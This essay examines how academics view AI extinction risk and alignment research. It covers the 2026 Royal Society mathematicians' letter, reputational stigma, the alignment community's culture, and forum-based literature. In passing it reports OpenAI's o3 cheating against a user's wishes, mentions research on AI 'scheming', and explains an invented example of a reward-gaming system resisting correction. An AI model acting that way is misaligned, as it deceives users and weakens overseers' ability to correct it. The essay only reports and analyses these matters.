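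In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a post introducing the letter on Terence Tao's blog, Green (2026) responds to the suspicion that talk of extinction is company hype. Green argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI systems are improving. Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter but could not sign it because of past collaborations with the AI industry.

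The signatories' main evidence was the improvement in AI's mathematical ability, which they were unusually well placed to judge. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open problems at the forefront of research. According to Oleksandr Kovalenko's Ukrainian summary of the letter, *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI* (2026), they reason that if AI can improve this quickly in mathematics, it may do so in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents and disinformation, so people should not dismiss warnings about those fields as exaggeration.

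That step is plausible, but more so for hacking than for biology. Mathematics suits AI training because a computer can often check an answer quickly and easily. Hacking is similar, since an attack either gets in or doesn't. Biology is less suited because somebody has to run the experiment. The signatories' independence from AI companies makes their testimony about capability more credible, but it doesn't make them experts on pandemics or on how institutions respond to danger. They also have a different kind of stake, because AI threatens their life's work.

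The letter had almost 200 signatories by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that another 500 mathematicians had endorsed it by November. These figures show that serious concern is no longer confined to a few eccentrics, but they don't show what percentage of mathematicians share it, because nobody knows how many read the letter and decided against signing. The Royal Society has roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members across all the sciences, and no comparable letter came from its chemists or physiologists. Some fellows may share the concern but hesitate to put their names to it.

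The Society's most visible response was a conference, "Mathematics in the age of AI", on 29 October. About 300 people attended at the Society's London headquarters and another 700 took part online. Green was one of the two conveners, and the programme included recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories who asked for a declaration of emergency had a conference in mind.

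### Doubting the research, not the risk

The letter does not commit its signatories to alignment research. According to Kovalenko, its requests were all political, though it contained no detailed plan for regulation and no call for a moratorium. Someone could sign it while believing that only governments can deal with the danger, or that nobody can.

Doubt about the research affects a career decision just as much as doubt about the risk. Suppose one economist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but thinks all alignment research combined would remove only a thousandth of that risk, because competition between companies will decide what happens. That economist expects the research to reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points. A colleague who puts the risk at only 1%, but thinks research could remove a tenth of it, expects a reduction of 0.1 points. The less worried economist has five times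 as much reason to want the research done. This may partly explain Gates's finding that researchers who accepted the alignment argument were no keener to work on alignment.

There are reasonable grounds for this pessimism. Großmann thinks alignment has no stable definition. If so, a theorist could work for years without knowing what would count as success. Results may arrive after companies have moved on to other kinds of systems. Companies may also ignore methods that make their products slower or more expensive. Some researchers fear that better control will make AI more useful and speed up the race to build it.

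Negative results can be valuable. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and his proof gave economists a clearer subject to work on. A proof that some form of supervision must fail against a more capable system would be useful to a regulator, even if it left the problem unsolved. But it would not help much if the regulator had no power to act on it, and a political scientist may have more to contribute to that problem than a mathematician.

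Alignment research can also be worthwhile to people who reject the catastrophic scenario. In the same survey of 475 AI researchers where 76% doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. A statistician who thinks extinction is science fiction can still want to prevent failures like the pneumonia model's.

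## Does working on AI extinction risk harm a reputation at home?

In the 2010s, AI researchers who worried that AI could cause human extinction faced open ridicule. Working on the subject probably still harms a researcher's reputation in some other disciplines, though no study seems to have measured by how much. The evidence is testimony, mostly from computer science and largely from one person, the Montreal AI professor David Krueger.

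### Ridicule in computer science

Krueger began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013, in one of the leading groups for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. In the serial memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls a labmate asking over drinks what would happen once AI surpassed humans. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth". The others thought this was crazy, even after Krueger explained. Krueger later argued on the group's mailing list with Yoshua Bengio, a supervisor who dismissed such fears at the time. The argument ran to 66 replies, 21 of them Krueger's.

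By 2016 people had become more polite. When Krueger told strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they called this "cool" and went on to describe their own algorithms, according to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*. Krueger felt like a cult member being humoured. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher, similarly told Transformer that academics had kept their distance because they felt the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

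Krueger told Transformer that most academics used to see alignment as "very fringe". Krueger also testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction from AI had long been a "taboo topic" and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they raised it, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

None of these accounts describes anyone losing a job, grant or promotion. Krueger's career went well, with an assistant professorship at Cambridge and then a post in Montreal. But Krueger worked in machine learning and could publish ordinary machine learning papers alongside work on extinction risk, which a historian could not. People who gave up the subject under pressure are also less likely to write memoirs about it.

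### From ridicule to a career

A chemist who publishes an alignment paper faces stigma if colleagues think less of the chemist's other work because of it. A chemistry department that only gives the paper no credit isn't necessarily punishing anyone, since it would probably give no credit for a paper on Byzantine law either.

Journal referees could act on such an opinion most easily, since they are usually anonymous. A referee who thinks the author has fallen in with a cult may read a proof less charitably or find the paper a poor fit for the journal. Some of the academics who spoke to Marius Hobbhahn in 2022 feared they would be unable to publish after changing subject, but no documented case supports this fear.

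Hiring and promotion committees rely on letters from outside experts, and one lukewarm letter can be enough for a candidate to be rejected. Even a few hostile colleagues can do damage. If one professor in ten objects strongly to the subject, a committee of eight people chosen at random has a 57% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁸). The documented case again suggests otherwise. While at Cambridge, David Krueger gave existential risk as a main reason for going into AI in a profile for the Future of Life Institute (*David Krueger*), so Cambridge evidently employed someone willing to say this in public.

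Students have been discouraged more directly. In the third part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that around the start of this decade, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Krueger had this conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference. Prospective students might similarly avoid a biologist whose interests could hurt them on the job market. In computer science, at least, other students sought the subject out. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* mentions seven doctoral students in Krueger's group at Cambridge.

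The evidence on grants is harder to interpret. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. Their reviewers may look down on it, or the agencies may have other priorities. The British government, by contrast, has paid economics professors to do alignment research.

Harvard's Division of Science helps to organise a series of book talks that included one on existential risk from AI, so at least one respectable institution is willing to be publicly associated with the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% during the evening, though an audience that starts at 50% is already unusually worried.

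### Private concern and public silence

Fear of stigma can hide how many people share a view, which sustains the fear. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In a department of 30 professors, 12 might privately take extinction risk seriously, but each might be willing to say so only after hearing three other professors say it first. Nobody starts, so everyone concludes that nobody else is worried. If three well-known professors visiting from other departments said over lunch that they took the risk seriously, all 12 would speak up, and the department would seem to have changed its mind even though its members' private views were the same as before.

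Some AI researchers have been guarded about their interest in extinction risk, though nobody knows how many. Krueger remembers that even in the 2020s some would raise the subject cautiously, dropping hints to see how the other person reacted. Someone who tried to estimate the size of the alignment field also reported meeting several academics who were interested in it but had never shown this publicly.

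The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krueger initiated in 2023, was an attempt to get people to speak openly about the risk of extinction from AI. Its single sentence ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The introduction acknowledges that such concerns can be "difficult to voice" and says one aim is to create "common knowledge", which in the technical sense means that people know others are worried, know that the others know it too, and so on. A published list of names can create this shared awareness, while private conversations cannot, however many there are.

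Signing has its own drawback, since signatories lose control over how others use the statement. Within days of the statement's release, the security expert Schneier (2023) concluded in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

Some researchers say nothing about extinction risk because they haven't thought about it, not because they are hiding concern. When Krueger arrived in Montreal, most colleagues had not considered the question. Pressure can also keep doubters quiet. Someone who doubts the risk may find it easier to say nothing at an AI safety organisation, or in a mathematics department whose most famous member has declared an emergency.

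### Respectable in some fields

In computer science, work on alignment became respectable before work on extinction risk did. Language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that users could not easily access, and alignment methods made the models more useful and easier to sell. Krueger describes the resulting attitude as "of course there is an alignment problem, but it's not an existential risk". A researcher could therefore gain standing by working on alignment but still lose it by working on extinction risk.

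The word "extinction" still provoked laughter in the spring of 2023. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes a White House press secretary who could not keep a straight face when a reporter asked about it. Later that year Lajoie and Sridhar, two professors at Bengio's institute in Montreal, helped make the case against worrying in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. By then Bengio had changed sides and signed the statement. Opinion has since moved a long way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. They may have had reasons other than extinction, but it is difficult to dismiss someone as a crank for worrying about extinction when that worry leads to the same conclusion most of the surveyed researchers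 reached.

Mathematics has changed faster, though less evenly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) lists enthusiasm, intimidation, indifference and concern among researchers' reactions to AI. It also warns, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that the industry has a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. A mathematician who agrees may think that a colleague who talks about dangerously capable AI is repeating the industry's exaggerations. Other mathematicians have been calling AI an emergency, so the same remark could help or harm a researcher's reputation, depending on their colleagues.

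In AI ethics, and in the parts of the social sciences and humanities close to it, the objection is more often moral. *Existential risk I don't get it* reports that the linguist Emily Bender has called talk of AI doom a huge distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The team that ran the large survey of AI researchers' worries presented its results as a "corrective to the media hype" in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A sociologist who worked on extinction risk among colleagues with these views would risk looking callous or gullible, which is arguably worse for a sociologist than looking eccentric.

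Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped their co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

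That is strong evidence of separation, but it needn't reflect contempt, since most researchers write with others who share their methods. Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of the same authors as mixed, because keywords from both fields appeared in their papers. Using the other side's vocabulary, at least, doesn't seem to end a career in computing. Conference papers in computing can't show whether it would harm a career in a sociology or literature department.

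Colleagues may also associate an outside researcher who works on AI risk with effective altruism, whatever its reputation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes a criticism of AI Impacts for its ties to the movement, whose reputation a critic described as deteriorating. Katja Grace of AI Impacts responded, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something." A professor of anthropology with no connection to effective altruism might still have to explain to colleagues that they aren't part of it.

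### Has the stigma gone?

In September 2026 the extinction debate reached the general public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

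These people work on AI safety for a living, so their candour is poor evidence of how a geologist's department would react. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society are better evidence, as is the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and told Quanta Magazine of a shift in research towards AI safety. They all spoke to their own profession under their own names, so the taboo on mentioning the subject has gone, at least in mathematics.

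But most of them are too senior to worry much about promotion. Social psychologists have long observed that groups forgive odd behaviour more readily in members who have already proved their worth, and few academics have proved theirs as thoroughly as a Fields medallist. The signatories of the 2023 statement also tend to be senior if they work outside computer science. Those near the top of the list include a distinguished professor of climate science at Rutgers and emeritus professors of law at Harvard and of electrical engineering at Stanford, while the assistant professors there mostly work on AI. Organisers put famous names first, so the top of the list exaggerates this pattern, but it still offers little reassurance to an associate professor of chemistry.

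Fame does more to protect researchers who speak about AI risk than to make their colleagues accept the idea. Stephen Hawking warned about AI in 2014, but it did not become a normal subject for physicists. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, started speaking about the risk in 2013. Krueger remembers deep learning researchers dismissing him as a relic of "good old fashioned AI", though Russell remained a Berkeley professor throughout.

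Plenty of respectable writers still reject the idea of AI extinction risk outright in public. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published after Coxon's resignation, the science writer Ball calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Ties to the AI industry may now harm a researcher's reputation more than working on extinction risk does. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society presumably stressed their independence from AI companies because they expected such ties to discredit them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Colleagues who think this way may accept that a professor who studies alignment at a university is doing something useful, but they would see one who joins OpenAI as making matters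 worse. This is an inference from what people say about the companies, and there is no good record of how departments treat colleagues who have gone to work for them.

### How to measure the penalty

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write the CV of a fictional mid-career economist, say, and ask real economists who have served on hiring committees whether they would shortlist the candidate. Every CV would have the same degrees, teaching record and dozen good economics papers. The rest would vary at random:

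- Three more economics papers, as a baseline.
- Three papers on an unrelated outside subject, such as the history of printing. A lower score than the baseline would be the ordinary cost of publishing elsewhere.
- Three alignment papers that never mention extinction. Any further drop would be a penalty for alignment itself.
- The same alignment papers, with a research statement that names extinction as the motive.
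- The same papers and statement, plus a year at a frontier AI company.

If committee members would shortlist half of the baseline candidates, detecting a fall to 40% would take about 390 assessments of each version, or nearly 2,000 in all (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). That is feasible in economics or physics but not in a small discipline. The method also suits mid-career posts better than senior ones, because a committee filling a senior chair would know the candidate did not exist.

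To test whether framing affects referees, an editor could send out the same theorem about supervising a better-informed agent with two different introductions, one about a company's auditors and one about an AI system that might escape human control. The mathematics would be identical, so any difference in the referees' scores would have to come from the framing.

Both experiments should also ask participants how they think their colleagues would judge the same work. If economists rate the alignment candidate fairly but expect their colleagues to object, much of the stigma is a mistaken belief about what others think, and publishing the results might reduce it.

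## Why does the alignment community's culture put some academics off?

A professor whose department has no objection to alignment work may still dislike the people who do it, or how they go about it. The alignment community here means the overlap between AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist network. Plenty of alignment researchers have little to do with it, but an outsider who starts reading and going to events will probably encounter it early. Most of its unusual habits began as sensible solutions to practical problems.

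### The habits a newcomer meets

People in this community attach numbers to beliefs that most academics would leave vague. "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, can come up as small talk. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the non-profit FAR.AI and asked them for a 60% or 90% confidence interval for the date of human-level AI. The numbers are meant to expose disagreement, since when two people both call a catastrophe "quite possible", one may mean 2% and the other 40%. Anyone who makes many forecasts this way can also be scored on them later.

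A statistician will ask what data support such a figure, and often there are none. Some insiders share this concern. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, told McLean that human-level AI within ten years was possible but that "you're not gonna get tons more info from the numbers". McLean also jokes about one of the project's own charts, which relied partly on guessing people's predictions from "the vibe of the conversation". People sympathetic to the field may like this candour, but a journal referee probably would not.

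The community is also in a hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to academics about AI safety as a doctoral student and now runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". If superintelligent AI may arrive in two years, it makes sense to share a rough result this week. A historian who spends six years on a book may see this as careless, or suspect that the deadline was invented to pressure people. People who think the decisive period will be over in two years also have little reason to recruit an economist and spend a year teaching them machine learning.

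The alignment community gives little weight to credentials because the field began outside universities. There were no degrees in alignment, so people judged each other by what they wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, never attended university. Judging people by their writing let in talented people whom a doctoral programme would have turned away, many of them young. A full professor who joins may get little credit for thirty years of work in another field and may report to someone younger than their own doctoral students.

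The professor may also find amateurs writing confidently about their subject. Krueger warned LessWrong's users that some established researchers place them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know just enough to feel sure of themselves. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, complained to McLean about people trusting loose analogies when they reason about "a topic you don't have any real expertise in".

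Small organisations often hire people they already know. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" and has to be vetted, while an acquaintance is much easier. This is an efficient way to avoid a bad hire when an organisation has no personnel department and little time, but a biologist with forty papers could reasonably resent being treated as an unknown. Universities have their own old-boy networks, but they usually advertise a post and make a committee defend its choice.

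Finally, work and private life overlap. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings, and some people who rarely live with, date or talk online to anyone outside the community. This helps them collaborate closely, and must have been a comfort when most other people thought their concerns were crazy. Academics often marry each other too, but few live with the person who decides on their grant. A 55-year-old with a family in another country will miss the dinners where people hear about jobs and projects, and may not want to attend them anyway.

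### Friends, reading lists and research problems

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI, began examining this community with four Princeton colleagues in 2022. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argues that the community's social life and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of technology and joins a campus group. Its members read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follow forums about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models, reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings, and eventually notices that one community has shaped most of the big decisions in their life.

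Such a student gets friends, career advice, a reading list and a research problem from the same people. Someone who arrives at 50, already with a research programme and a set of friends, has missed the stages at which others learned what to read and whom to trust, which would be awkward even if everyone were welcoming.

Ahmed described the interviews behind this research in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Most interviewees were very earnest, and not all were effective altruists. They came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and Ahmed thinks the community is less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss AI risk without stigma. If so, earlier ridicule helped make the community close-knit, which now makes outsiders suspicious.

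Ahmed is a critic as well as an observer, and wants interviewers to ask the field's leading figures "what we stand to lose if they're wrong". In the same 2024 conversation, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The earliest of those forecasts comes due in 2027, and AI's progress in mathematics and software has not discredited them.

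The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In a podcast by Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors said that several of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because reviewers in computing disliked criticism of their own community. The contributors therefore reviewed each other's work, in what one editor called a "supportive peer review process". This process is open to some of the same objections as a forum where friends comment on each other's work. The paper also doesn't measure how many academics the community drives away, since its subject is how the community works.

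### What insiders call mistakes

McLean asked the 17 experts whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Eight called it too insular, and nine thought it had relied too heavily on abstract arguments. Two criticised its dismissal of AI ethics, and two wanted more contact with universities. Another two objected to jargon and science-fiction language, which can sound "culty" to outsiders. Four thought some people in the community pushed extreme or weird views, though one person rejected this worry. Krueger thought the community was too timid, since saying something like "AI might take over" gets attention and makes the concern clear.

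Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She remembered people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were arriving and that the field was less fun than it used to be. This is one person's recollection, but a professor who overheard such complaints would be unlikely to come back.

More than eight experts may have found the field insular, because the question was open and not every topic came up in every interview. However, McLean deliberately looked for a range of opinions, could not get an interview with anyone from MIRI, and interviewed only people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The last interview was in February 2024. The results show that respected insiders share some of the outsiders' complaints, which makes it hard to attribute those complaints to ignorance or hostility.

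### Who is an expert on human values?

Academics commonly complain that alignment researchers work on human values but ignore the people who study them. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, told McLean that many AI safety researchers misunderstand norms because they don't consult the social sciences. They often assume that everyone shares a list of values, which an AI system could learn. Hadfield describes norms as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that persist because of how people respond to each other. For example, a sign may still tell visitors to wear a mask long after everyone has stopped. A competent adult can see that the rule no longer applies, except perhaps in a hospital, but an AI system trained to obey the sign would get this wrong.

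In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that governments and universities should consult experts on the social side of AI at least as readily as technical experts, who often speak about social effects they have never studied. This fits the experience of the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had to tell interested colleagues that the field would probably not respect their expertise.

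Alignment researchers can reply that outsiders often propose ideas the field has already tried. An ethicist might suggest giving a model a clear statement of the right values, but that doesn't ensure the model will act on them. OpenAI's o3, for example, cheated even though it could tell that the user would object. Researchers who have explained this many times may be short with the next newcomer, even one whose expertise the field needs.

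The same thing happens in the other direction. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and his co-authors warned that research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, resembles attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. A comparative psychologist would have known this history already. Such experts can contribute most if they learn what alignment researchers have tried, but somebody has to be willing to teach them.

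### Safety and ethics researchers

Researchers in AI ethics might seem the obvious people to bring social science into alignment. As the network analysis by Roytburg and Miller showed, though, the two communities seldom write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers themselves contain. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. This gave four categories:

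| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: both fields' concerns appear, with little discussion of the other's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging: discusses disagreements and builds something shared | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: rejects the other field's approach | 32 |

The 95.4% sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but the scores don't show whether anyone refused. There is no particular reason for a paper on making image classifiers more reliable to discuss workplace surveillance, yet one that doesn't would still be classed as disengaged. The classification is also uncertain in borderline cases. When the two researchers checked a sample by hand, their first judgements agreed only moderately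 with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

Open hostility was rare and came mostly from the ethics papers. About 1.5% of them confronted AI safety, for example by arguing that fear of losing control assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack, while only 0.3% of the safety papers confronted AI ethics. In print, safety researchers seem more inclined to ignore AI ethics than to attack it. Two of McLean's interviewees thought many colleagues had been too quick to dismiss ethical concerns because extinction was "infinitely more important", an attitude that may come out more in conversation than in papers.

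The two fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Roughly 30% of the bridging papers and a similar share of the confrontational ones dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. The confrontational papers often questioned whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. A political philosopher could work on that question with either community, but would likely face disagreement.

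### Public controversies

Some academics know the community mainly from bad publicity. In February 2023 Time magazine reported seven women's accounts of misconduct in effective altruism, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's main organisations, commissioned an outside investigation, and one of its trustees resigned. Nobody has established whether harassment is more common in the movement than in universities, which have also had many cases. But in the movement a victim's employer, funder and landlord may all be friends, so the victim has more to lose by complaining.

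A month earlier, Bostrom had apologised for a 1996 email that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom repudiated the email, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned it. Critics found the apology evasive because it left others to answer whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford University investigation had accepted the apology as sincere and not found him to be racist.

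The broadest attack came in 2024 from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist prominent in AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had spent ten years in the movements the pair criticise. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements either hope that technology will transform humanity or give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas to eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why large companies invested in AI but not why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On this account, the founders had come to believe, through these movements, that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction.

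Some insiders accept part of the history. Filan told McLean that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". The acronym is less useful for describing people who work in AI safety today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to treat them all as committed longtermists, and Ahmed's interviews support this. The origin of a worry also doesn't show whether it is correct. A geneticist or a historian of race might accept all this and still not want to explain the connection to colleagues.

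### What the culture does well

The same habits have advantages. A stranger can post a criticism of a well-known researcher's work and get a careful answer within days. Transformer's article is mostly critical, but it credits the forums with detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Donors have backed people with no track record. An established academic who is tired of committees may find this refreshing.

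Fast criticism does not replace checking, however. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny and only one person read the papers, but the finding suggests a useful job for experimental scientists, who know how to repeat someone else's work.

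The community's openness also has limits. Anyone can comment, but joining a small team may still depend on knowing its members, and Transformer reports that MATS has become almost as hard to get into as Harvard. The community's willingness to take chances on unproven people is a great help to a 23-year-old, but a chemistry professor already has a substantial record and wants it to count.

Some of what puts academics off is common across computing. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, describe feeling like outsiders in AI research that had nothing to do with alignment. In one data science course, an assignment on predicting insurance risk required students to delete patients with unusual records. The three noticed that people like themselves were among those they had to remove. They are graduate students trained in computer science, writing about their own experience,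 but a sociologist might react the same way in any machine learning department.

### Has new money changed the culture?

The field no longer depends on one circle of donors. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 as half a dozen national bodies entered the field, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. British civil service rules normally require open competition for jobs, so applicants to the AI Security Institute should not need personal connections there. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both the safety and ethics communities.

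The field's funding has probably changed faster than its people. When a company or ministry wants someone who understands alignment, many of the experienced candidates come from the old network. Ahmed and colleagues expected members of that network to carry their ideas into industry, universities and government, so hiring could spread the network's culture as well as dilute it. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* still described a technical community, focused on extinction, that had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition.

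Nobody seems to have measured the change, for instance by asking new staff whether they knew anyone in the field before they applied. It is probably uneven. An economist who takes a British government grant can stay in an ordinary economics department and encounter the old community mostly through its writing, but one who joins a ten-person non-profit in Berkeley may find that little has changed since 2022.

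## Can an academic follow a literature written on forums?

Academics can follow the alignment literature without joining the community, and nearly all of it is free to read. Finding the relevant parts is harder, and so is recognising ideas they already know under different names. Much recent research appears in ordinary papers, but many of the older arguments and much of the papers' vocabulary come from posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

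### Who may post, and what readers see

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators check every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. In a guide for new users, LessWrong's lead moderator warns of "particularly high standards" for newcomers who write about AI, and says that moderators may reject a post that shows no awareness of earlier discussion. Users also expect each other to know certain concepts, as people at a mathematics conference expect each other to know calculus. Many of these concepts come from the Sequences, about 700 blog posts on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. At ten minutes each, they would take almost three working weeks to read, though there is a selection of 50 for beginners.

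A philosopher would find much of this material familiar. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that the Sequences were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas a reader could find elsewhere with some effort, and 15% original ideas.

Votes affect how long a post stays visible. LessWrong ranks new posts by their age and their karma, the score from readers' votes. Users with more karma have more powerful votes, whatever subject they earned it on, so a visiting mathematician can have less influence over the ranking of a theorem than a popular writer on dating. Readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can promote a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Moderators also feature about three posts a week and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

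The Alignment Forum is more exclusive than LessWrong. The same team runs both sites, and Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, but only members can post to the Alignment Forum without review or promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. The forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* puts the membership at 50 to 100 and says that "the bar for membership is higher than working on AI Alignment professionally". Usually several members must already be excited about a person's work. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator mentions other routes, such as attending the right event or being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. A famous economist who is new to alignment would not qualify.

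*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a researcher whom the moderators turned down for membership after a "long and opaque process". The researcher had co-written a post for the forum summarising 70 papers on how to interpret AI models, and thought getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than becoming a member. A moderator replied that membership was more like a seat on a conference committee than permission to submit a paper. The moderator also admitted a possible blind spot about interpretability, partly because researchers could publish that work in ordinary computer science journals.

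Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly to the AI Alignment Forum. Submissions appear on LessWrong immediately, and moderators promise a decision within three days, which is faster than most journals. They also promise at least a sentence of explanation for any rejection. An outsider can therefore get a hearing without being a member, though a professor may dislike waiting for strangers to promote a comment.

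### Why a literature search misses so much

Suppose an economist wants to know what alignment researchers have written about measures that stop working once people optimise them. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, posted on LessWrong a classification of four ways this can happen. David Manheim then worked with him to rewrite and expand it into a paper, which they released in 2018.

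The economist could find that paper with an academic search engine, but most posts never become papers. Databases such as Scopus and Web of Science cover journals, books and conference proceedings, so they miss the forums. A general web search finds posts only for someone who knows which words to type. An economist who searches for "principal and agent" may never see a discussion of "mesa-optimisers" about much the same conflict.

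Tracing an idea through the forums is difficult too. LessWrong lists the later posts that link to a given post, which works like a citation index but covers little beyond the forums. The most important objection may be in a comment several replies down, and the author may never revise the post, so someone who reads posts as finished papers could easily mistake an abandoned idea for an accepted one.

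The Alignment Forum's official reading list is of limited help. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends four series of posts by researchers from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and DeepMind. One newcomer who followed the advice in 2021 found the first series confusing and only later discovered how much else there was to read. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. The forum's staff agreed that it needed updating, but it still recommended the same four series in September 2026.

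### A sentence in translation

A forum post might contain a sentence like this invented example: "A mesa-optimiser that Goodharts its reward has instrumentally convergent reasons not to be corrigible." In plainer words, training may produce a system with a goal of its own. If that goal is to score well regardless of the quality of the work, the system has a reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes. All four technical terms have close counterparts in other disciplines.

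Goodharting a measure means optimising it until it no longer tracks what people care about. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell said much the same about social indicators, and economists have modelled contracts under which workers neglect whatever their employer does not measure.

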